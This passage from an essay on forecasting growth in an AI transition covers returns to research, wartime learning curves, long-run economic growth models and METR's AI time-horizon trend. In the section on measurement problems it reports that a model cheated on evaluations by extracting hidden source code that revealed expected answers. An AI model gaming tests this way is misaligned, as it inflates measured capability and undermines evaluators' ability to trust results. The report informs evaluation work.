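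Guzey and colleagues also question the figure of 18 for chips. They start from Bloom and colleagues' own lower figure of 8, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors. They halve it by assuming that half of the remaining research concerned solar cells, sensors and other products. They then suppose that the average researcher had a quarter as many ideas because talented people left for software, and that ageing firms became half as efficient. Together, these assumptions turn an 8-fold rise in the effort needed into a halving. Guzey and colleagues don't believe this happened, and offer it only to show how fragile the estimate is. Bloom and colleagues' method already adjusts for talent to the extent that salaries reflect it, so the assumption about talent may count some of the same decline twice.

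If this criticism is partly right and effective effort rose only 4-fold, then effort grew by about 3.2% a year, and r for chips is about 11 instead of 5. Overstating the growth of effort understates the returns to research. A forecaster who accepts the effort reading therefore has reason to expect more acceleration from extra research if the criticism holds.

In many fields, researchers can't measure research effort. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen for two centuries, but they couldn't work out how to add together the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The fields they did study have tidy data and may not be typical. They also acknowledge that research could be getting harder within every existing field while inventing new fields stays as easy as ever. They think this is unlikely, because the number of people looking for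 new fields would have had to stay constant while the population and the rest of research grew.

### Why steady trends can't show that effort matters

A sceptic could accept all of these figures and still hold the calendar reading, because dividing one growth rate by another gives a positive r for any two growing quantities, whether or not one causes the other. If the chip industry's spending on coffee grew by 7% a year, the same calculation would also give "returns to coffee" of 5.

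Bloom and colleagues tested an assumption of many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep growth constant (λ = 1 and β = 0). Under that assumption, 18 times the effort should have brought 18 times the growth. The chip data are strong evidence against those models, but not against the calendar reading.

Erdil and colleagues propose that forecasters rely on a measure of effort only if it fits the data significantly better than the assumption that λ is 0. They report that often no available measure passes this test. Effort usually grows smoothly, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time, and progress can be uneven for reasons unrelated to the number of researchers. The chess program Stockfish's efficiency, for example, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. A few decades of data like this contain little information about λ, so failing the test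 doesn't show that research is useless.

### Production that rises and falls

Factories provide a better test because their output sometimes changes sharply. These changes help distinguish Moore's law, in which cost falls with time, from Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed Wright's law in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture.

When production grows steadily, the laws make the same prediction. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, then 30% annual growth in cumulative production lowers cost by about 8% a year, and 90% growth lowers it by about 19%. Small fluctuations in production do little to distinguish the laws, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths them out.

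Falling costs can also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose that outside inventions cut a product's cost by 5% a year and that experience has no effect. Suppose also that demand would grow by 5% a year if the price stayed the same, and that each 1% fall in price adds another 1%. Production then grows by about 10% a year and doubles about every seven years, during which the cost falls by about 29%. An analyst who looked only at cost and cumulative production would wrongly conclude that each doubling of experience cuts costs by 29%.

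A good test therefore needs production to change unevenly and for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War nearly meets both conditions. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and output later levelled off and fell. The military ordered what it needed for the fighting. In March 1942, the War Production Board listed three criteria for placing contracts, which began with speed of delivery and did not include price.

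Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets on this period. The first contains monthly figures for the labour hours needed to make 152 kinds of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 series from Ford's archives. The second contains an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for military contracts.

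Wartime production was unusual because output rose and then fell quickly, as it did for Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling. That suggests that costs depend more on accumulated experience than on the current rate of production, but steady improvement over time could also explain the decline. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had to compare many products whose output rose and fell at different times.

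They estimated the following equation, in which c is cost, Z is cumulative production, and Δ means the change from one month to the next:

Δ log c = −a − b · Δ log Z

The constant a is the part of the fall in cost that happens every month regardless of the product's own output, and b measures the effect of experience. In the labour data, costs fell by an average of 6.6% a month while cumulative production grew by about 20% a month. With b estimated at about 0.22, experience accounts for about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall. The other 2.2 points, a third of the total, are the time trend, a.

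| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Share credited to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour, 152 series | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% |

The shares average about half but are imprecise. When the researchers changed their assumptions about how much of each product firms had made before the war, the share for time often rose, but under plausible assumptions it never exceeded about 70%. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when they gave each series its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide. The results for labour were more robust. Products also varied widely, and some hardly responded to experience.

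Studies of single products differ on what experience represents. Lafond and colleagues cite work on Liberty ships, mass-produced in American yards, in which much of the apparent learning came from better equipment. They also cite a study of the B-17 bomber in which productivity stopped improving when production slowed. They did not find the same pattern across their own data.

Some of the effect that the researchers attribute to time probably came from the war effort too. A trend of 2.2% a month, continued for ten years, would cut the labour needed for an aircraft by more than 90%, which the passage of time alone is unlikely to do. More plausibly, new machinery and the rapid growth of government research helped many products at once. The researchers had no monthly figures for research on each product, and they acknowledge that the effects of research could inflate their estimates for both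 experience and time. They doubt that the problem is large, because much military research aimed to improve weapons rather than make them cheaper. The trend in unit costs, about 5% a year, is easier to believe as ordinary background progress.

The idea that progress depends only on the passage of time doesn't fit these data well. Military orders made production surge, and costs fell faster for products whose experience grew faster. But a product's own experience doesn't explain everything, because costs also fell for reasons unrelated to it. Forecasters should expect effort to matter, while allowing for some progress that seems to come with time, part of which may be due to unmeasured effort.

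### What a sudden increase in effort would do

The wartime results cover a few years of manufacturing, so they don't give a value of λ for chip research. This leaves a large gap in any forecast of the AI transition, because data from steady growth determine only r, the ratio of λ to β. Under steady growth, a technology with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 has the same history as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. But the immediate response to a sudden change in effort depends on λ alone, so the two would respond differently.

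The table shows this for a technology that has improved as fast as chips, by 35% a year while effort grew 7% a year. It covers two cases, one where effort stops growing and one where it jumps to ten times its old level and stays there. When effort is constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year, so the totals are easy to calculate.

| Assumption | Doublings in ten years if effort stops growing | Doublings in ten years if effort jumps tenfold |
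|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.2 | 3.8 | 15 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| λ = 0.25, β = 0.05 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Calendar reading | 5 | 5 |

All four assumptions fit the past equally well, since each gives five doublings per decade if effort keeps growing at its old rate. Five doublings would make the technology 32 times better, 7.8 would make it about 220 times better, and 15 would make it about 33,000 times better. Any given technology may not have that much room left to improve. The calculation also leaves out factories and other physical limits, as well as any feedback from better chips to faster research, which would matter most for AI software.

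The evidence on λ is thin. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their baseline, partly because economists don't agree on a better value. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that combined many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which suggests a value well below 1. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower when effort rises quickly. A country that tried to double its research within a year would have to hire less talented people, and many of them would duplicate each other's work.

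AI would change these problems but not remove them. Every copy of an AI researcher would be as talented as the first, so talent would not run out in the same way. But identical copies might be especially likely to have the same ideas. An AI transition could also increase research effort much faster than chip makers ever did.

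## How the growth rate changed in earlier transitions

The data on chips and crops cover less than a century. Over a longer period, the growth rate rose with larger changes such as the arrival of farming and industry, so "the historical rate" depends on how far back a forecaster looks. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but growth of the world economy has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. A forecaster who extends the 150-year trend expects growth to continue at the same rate, while one who extends the 10,000-year trend expects it to speed up again.

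### Growth in separate modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a series of growth modes, in each of which the world economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate until a faster mode overtakes it. He uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back to two million BC. Most people lived close to subsistence until recently, so the older figures are in effect estimates of population.

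His preferred model has three growth modes, and the shift from one to the next can be sudden or gradual. He adds the growth of animal brains for comparison.

| What was growing | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150 times |
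| Farming economy | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times |

Hanson then supposes that the next change will be as large as one of these three. That would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If it doubled every 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the six years after the new mode became noticeable than in the previous two million years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode this fast within the next century.

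The estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson's other model adds four exponentials together and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the industrial change into a mode that doubles every 58 years, starting in 1730, and one that doubles every 15 years, starting in 1903. The same reasoning applied to this model gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years.

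Later growth also counts against the preferred model. In that model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the overall growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, or a doubling about every 12.5 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, so a mode with a 6.3-year doubling time may not exist.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less precise, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the method. He checked both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential model then predicted 35-fold growth by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

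Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why growth didn't speed up earlier. Before a new mode takes over, it should already exist as a small part of the economy that grows unusually fast. One candidate he gives is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Computer hardware, which had doubled every year or two for decades when he wrote, could play the same role in the next transition. But Hanson notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

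### Kurzweil's single law

Kurzweil describes one continuing process rather than Hanson's separate growth modes. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he says that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which then create the next stage. Evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that the rate doubles every decade, so the 21st century will bring as much progress as 20,000 years at today's rate.

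The arithmetic is roughly right. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years produces about 15,000 years of progress in a century, or about 20,000 if all of each decade is counted at its final rate. The meaning of "a year of progress" is much less clear. If it is a fixed absolute gain, a rate that doubles every decade is just steady growth of 7.2% a year, which world output did not have. If it is a fixed percentage gain, an economy that grew by 3% in 1970 would have grown by 96% in 2020, and world output did not do that either.

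Kurzweil's law also awkwardly combines the two readings of a trend, as progress per unit of research effort and as progress per year. He argues that progress accelerates because better tools speed up research, but he predicts that the rate will double every ten years. If progress depends on tools, there is no obvious reason for the rate to keep doubling on that schedule. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* makes a more modest point that these problems don't affect, which is that forecasters who assume today's rate of progress will underestimate the future if the rate is rising.

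### More people find more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers an explanation of why growth sped up. It has three steps:

1. Everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, and each person has some chance of having one. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. Population rises until income per person falls back to its old level.
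3. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population.

With A again for technology, write p for population and g for research productivity per person. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is A·p^(α−1). If it stays constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Since technology grows at the rate g·p, this gives:

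(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

Each time population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If this continued, population would become infinite in a finite time, like the speed of Yudkowsky's chips.

The estimates Kremer uses roughly fit this pattern until the 1960s. Around 10,000 BC, the world population was about 4 million and grew by 0.0045% a year. In 1750, it was about 720 million and grew by 0.45% a year, and in the 1960s it was 3 billion and grew by 2% a year.

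Kremer's simplest version assumes that a constant population could keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. He also fits a version in which improvements get harder to find. If the whole population counts as research effort, this second version has λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6 in the standard growth equation, so r is 2. Growth still accelerates, because better technology produces more people and research effort grows faster and faster.

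His best evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World, but not all at the same time. If larger populations find more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
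|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs, fire-making or bone tools |

The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of all five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

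This comparison tests the calendar reading better than any steady trend does, because all of these regions had roughly the same number of years in which to progress but made very different amounts of progress. Years alone therefore didn't determine progress. The comparison can't show that the number of inventors made all the difference, though, because five regions are a small sample and large continents also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

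### Projecting ten thousand years forward

Roodman fits a curve to world output from 10,000 BC, when he puts it at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. Without its random shocks, his model is:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. A doubling that took 20 years would be followed by doublings of about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the infinite series of doublings would end after 63 years.

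The shocks represent events like the Black Death, whose effects carry forward into later growth. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories, and actual history stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Starting from 2019, the median year in which the model's output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Roodman (2026) still arrives at 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

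Roodman's model fits the past well but forecasts infinite output, which is impossible. He takes this as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter. For example, inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but still allows very large output. In one of his simulations, a growing economy uses up its natural resources, and explosive growth turns into a collapse. He therefore takes the forecast as evidence that the world economy is unstable, with AI as the most plausible route to another explosion.

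The 2047 date is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because the range assumes that the model has the right form, and Roodman's own tests cast doubt on that. When he fits the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than the model would lead us to expect, even when it is fitted to all the earlier data, and output since 1990 has been surprisingly low. A smooth curve seems to miss both how suddenly growth sped up in the Industrial Revolution and how steady it has been recently.

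### Unreliable figures and a one-off change

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient figures are too unreliable to support a long-run law. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson (2000) similarly complains that an older set of prehistoric estimates cites no sources, and he replaced those estimates in his own series.

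Changing one of Kremer's population estimates can turn an apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. On his figures, population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50% higher than his estimate, average growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

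Garfinkel thinks a one-off increase in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a trend of accelerating growth going back to the first farmers. Before the Industrial Revolution, economies depended on plants for nearly all their energy, few people could read, and almost nobody did organised research. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of how these things changed together in England, in which trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. If so, growth sped up because of a particular set of changes, and Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect another speed-up.

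In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the exponent B equals 1, when any value above 0 also leads to infinite output. Roodman is correct, but the ancient data don't establish that B was above 0. When Garfinkel estimated B from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range ran from −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

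Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 may be useless. He argued that dropping them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but leaves the rest, including the clear acceleration since 1500. He also doubted that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies supports a sudden change, because if seven things each affect growth and change at different times, growth should rise gradually. Garfinkel answered that these things did change within the same few centuries, probably because some of them caused others.

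A more recent analysis falls between the two positions. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) models population as growing exponentially until about 3000 BC and faster than exponentially after that, with a switch to a still faster curve around 1693. It relies on population estimates for the same distant centuries, so it can't settle whether those estimates are reliable.

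Neither side's position makes it safe to assume that the last century's growth rate will continue. Roodman points out that Hanson's model also has sudden changes and still leads us to expect a very large one. Christiano concludes "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record, which he considers a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. That seems about right. Garfinkel gives good reasons to distrust a date like 2047, but a one-off change in the past shows that growth rates can shift for reasons that earlier growth data would not have revealed.

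### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's mechanism depends on extra output leading to extra people, and this stopped happening. As technology improved faster, population could not keep up, so income per person rose. At higher incomes, people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Output kept growing, but it no longer produced a matching increase in the number of potential inventors.

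Davidson argues that this fall in birth rates, together with standard growth theory, explains both the long acceleration and the 150 steady years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives the reasoning. In standard growth models, growth accelerates if more output leads to more people. If population instead grows exponentially and ideas get harder to find, the same models produce growth at a constant rate, which would explain why the growth rate hasn't risen since 1880.

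With Kremer's fitted values, population growth of 1% a year eventually supports technological growth of 2%, and 0.5% supports only 1%. Growth has held up better than these values imply, partly because a rising share of people became researchers. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, far more than the population. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so even the century of steady growth depended on a temporary increase.

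The last 150 years are the better guide to future growth if the number of researchers depends on how many children people have. The last 10,000 years become relevant again if the economy can turn its output into more researchers, as it could if AI systems did the research and firms could build more of them.

### From natural selection to human culture

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that the pace of progress depends on what is doing the improving. His example was a much older transition, from natural selection to human design. Mutations occur at random, and a useful one spreads only through descendants, over many generations. A person can imagine a tool before making it, and a neighbour can copy it the same day. New designs therefore began to appear orders of magnitude faster, and a forecast based on the old pace would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky expected AI to bring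 another change of this kind, possibly a larger one, because an AI system might redesign its own mind, whereas people accumulated knowledge while their brains stayed much the same.

Roodman sees a similar transition in the emergence of language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He suggests that before then, a new way of making handaxes may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever invented it.

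The argument gives a convincing reason to doubt that progress has a natural pace per year, but it is much harder to derive a number from it. In Hanson's table, the hunting economy doubled 150 times as fast as the largest animal brain, but he warns that the two are not directly comparable, because one is the output of a species and the other is the size of an organ. Fast growth also doesn't imply fast innovation, since the number of people carrying a virus can double in a week.

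In Hanson's preferred model, farming made growth about 250 times faster and industry made it about 140 times faster, though people in both eras had essentially the same brains as the hunters before them. Large accelerations can therefore happen without a new kind of mind, through denser populations and better ways of sharing knowledge. This supports the claim that growth rates can jump, but it makes it harder to infer the size of a jump from the arrival of a new kind of mind.

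There are also very few cases. The shift from natural selection to human culture happened once. Farming is the best later example because people in the Americas developed it independently of the Old World. Industry started in one place and spread from there. Hanson's three speed-ups belong to a single history in which each stage depended on the one before, so they are far from independent.

On Roodman's dates, people could talk for at least 30,000 years before farming began, and for most of that time they lived on wild plants and animals that they did little to improve. A new kind of mind can evidently exist for a long time before it changes the growth rate much, if it has little control over what it depends on. AI could change the growth rate far sooner, because it would begin in an economy that already has laboratories and factories.

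## Extending AI trends and modelling what drives them

Forecasters can predict AI progress by extending a measured trend or by modelling and forecasting the inputs behind it, such as computing power and research staff. As with Moore's law and Wright's law, the two methods give the same forecast only while the inputs keep growing at their old rates. In an AI transition, the two forecasts could differ by years.

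### The case for trusting a curve

Some forecasters give a trend a lot of weight even when they can't explain it. They argue that the causes anyone can name are usually only part of what drives progress. Profit and competition underlie those causes and push people to look for a new method when an old one reaches its limits. The trend in transistor density, for example, continued after the trend in processor speed ended. An expert on one method can often see where it will stop working but can't describe a replacement that nobody has invented yet, so people who point to specific obstacles tend to predict the end of a trend too early.

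This is a good reason to give past trends some weight. How much depends on which kinds of trend have such a good record, and the argument is vague about that. Extrapolation did fairly well in Farmer and Lafond's test of technology costs, but it is less reliable for national economies. Spain's economy grew steadily for more than a decade before the financial crisis, and a forecaster who extended that growth another ten years from 2009 would have been badly wrong. There is also a selection effect, since trends like Moore's law are famous because they lasted.

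Both sides agree that physical limits will eventually flatten every curve, but they disagree about when. Early data can't settle this, because the first part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. After five years it reaches 32 with no ceiling and 31 with a ceiling of 1,000. After twelve years it reaches about 4,100 with no ceiling and 800 with one. If someone estimates the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the first five years, a 3% error in the data could move the estimate from 1,000 to a million. For AI, the same data may fit a ceiling slightly above today's systems or one far above human ability.

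### The time horizon as a test case

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the best-known trend in AI capability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. They then estimated each system's time horizon, which is how long a task takes those people if the system has a 50% chance of completing it. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any system doubled about every seven months.

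METR's Time Horizon 1.1 release (January 2026), which uses more tasks than its earlier estimates, gives a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024. That is growth of about 17-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, so even people working from the same estimates disagree considerably about the current rate.

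A forecaster in early 2025 would have seen only the slower trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released that February, has a horizon of about one hour in METR's January table. At the slower rate, the longest horizon would have reached about 3.3 hours a year later. Doubling every 89 days would have taken it to about 17 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The margin of error was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the 3.3 hours expected from the slower trend.

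A forecast made with another year of data also soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The old trend implied a little under 20, but she allowed for the possibility that progress had sped up. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she was guessing more than 100 hours. That is roughly what the faster trend implies. Doubling every 89 days for ten months would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 130 hours, while doubling every seven months would raise it to only 32.

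### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI tested whether the change was real by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added another observation and repeated the test. This penalises curves that match the past closely but forecast badly.

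A pair of straight lines gave the best forecasts on three measures: METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a general capability index and a mathematics index. One line is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other is for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. There were also few early results, so the test could easily have missed a change.

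A pair of straight lines describes steady progress that changes pace once. Several curves that keep accelerating fit the data nearly as well, so a forecaster can't tell from the study whether to extend the new rate or expect it to rise further. The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards correct results.

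The change partly supports the argument for extrapolating trends. People found a new way to improve AI systems, and forecasters who expected progress to stall were wrong. But the trend also became steeper, which a line fitted in early 2025 could not have shown.

The new driver may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If that share rises from 1% to 50%, spending on reinforcement learning grows 50-fold on top of any growth in the total, but the share can't grow 50-fold again. Extending the fast trend for five years therefore assumes that developers will find something else to scale up.

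### Problems with the measure

The horizon has become hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Cotra counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the newer set, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, one or two results can change the estimate substantially.

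Some systems also exploit flaws in the tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence from this update and describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises press coverage of the results. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to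 design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Figures from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February.

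Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the companies' figures with the benchmark trend at 80% reliability. He finds that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The benchmark trend implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how people estimate task lengths. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the task's field could be up to ten times faster.

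Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, if the tasks in each group were similar in both months. Naam's comparison is more useful for forecasting when AI systems must work reliably without supervision, while the lower success rates are more informative when people will check the work and discard failures.

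Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how fast ability is growing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two might take a larger or smaller advance than doubling it from 50 hours to 100. Cotra suggests a reason why the later doubling could take a smaller advance. People can rarely split an hour of debugging among several programmers, but they routinely split a project that takes months into pieces that take days. If AI systems could do the same, a system that handled 80-hour tasks dependably might make progress on projects of any length. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. If it works even partly, the horizon could rise sharply without a comparable jump in research effort or underlying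 ability.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model the causes of the trend in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025. They start from the fact that computing power, or compute, grew exponentially over the same years as the horizon. Write Y for the horizon, C for the compute used to train a system, E for the compute used in research experiments and A for the quality of the algorithms. The model has two equations:

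- Y = F(A·C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In the first equation, better algorithms act like extra training compute, and the function F converts the total into a time horizon. The second is the standard growth equation with experimental compute as the only research input, so it leaves out researchers, whether human or AI.

The result follows in three steps:

1. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at r times that rate, where r is λ/β.
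2. The horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, which in this model requires F to be a power law. Each 1% increase in A·C then raises the horizon by a fixed percentage, γ.
3. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the horizon grows at the rate γ·(1 + r)·g.

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of r for OpenAI of about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve about 3.7-fold and A·C grows about 15-fold. The horizon then grows about 3.4-fold a year, so it doubles every 6.8 months, very close to the historical seven. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would take about 14 months to double.

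To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of C. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes across families and benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data.

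This is reasonable evidence about training compute, though the researchers inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores and the lines flattened slightly at the top. It doesn't test the second equation, because models with the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve. The claim that progress would slow in proportion to compute also depends on that equation.

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves at the end of 2028,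 a milestone due one year later arrives a year late, and one due three years later arrives three years late. When the researchers allowed for the flattening in their test data, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

The model leaves out research labour, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which better AI software speeds up AI research and improves itself without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model would stop applying if such a process began. In an appendix, they include researchers as a second input. Using OpenAI's recent staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

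Staff numbers hardly matter in that calculation because they grow slowly, but AI systems doing research could be far more numerous than human staff. With the same values, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people that quickly, but AI systems might add labour at that rate. This assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce compute, which is one of the main points in dispute about automated research.

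The model also predicts that steady growth in compute will produce steady growth in the horizon, so it predicts the acceleration since November 2025 no better than extrapolating the trend does. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, an opinion newsletter, notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better training data may explain some of that improvement.

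The model's figures also leave out the compute that companies use to run finished AI models, which has become an important research input. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. A forecaster can still use the model by entering a newer compute projection in the web tool that Whitfill and colleagues provide, but she would also have to decide whether to count spending on AI agents as compute, labour or both.

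### Separating compute, staff and time

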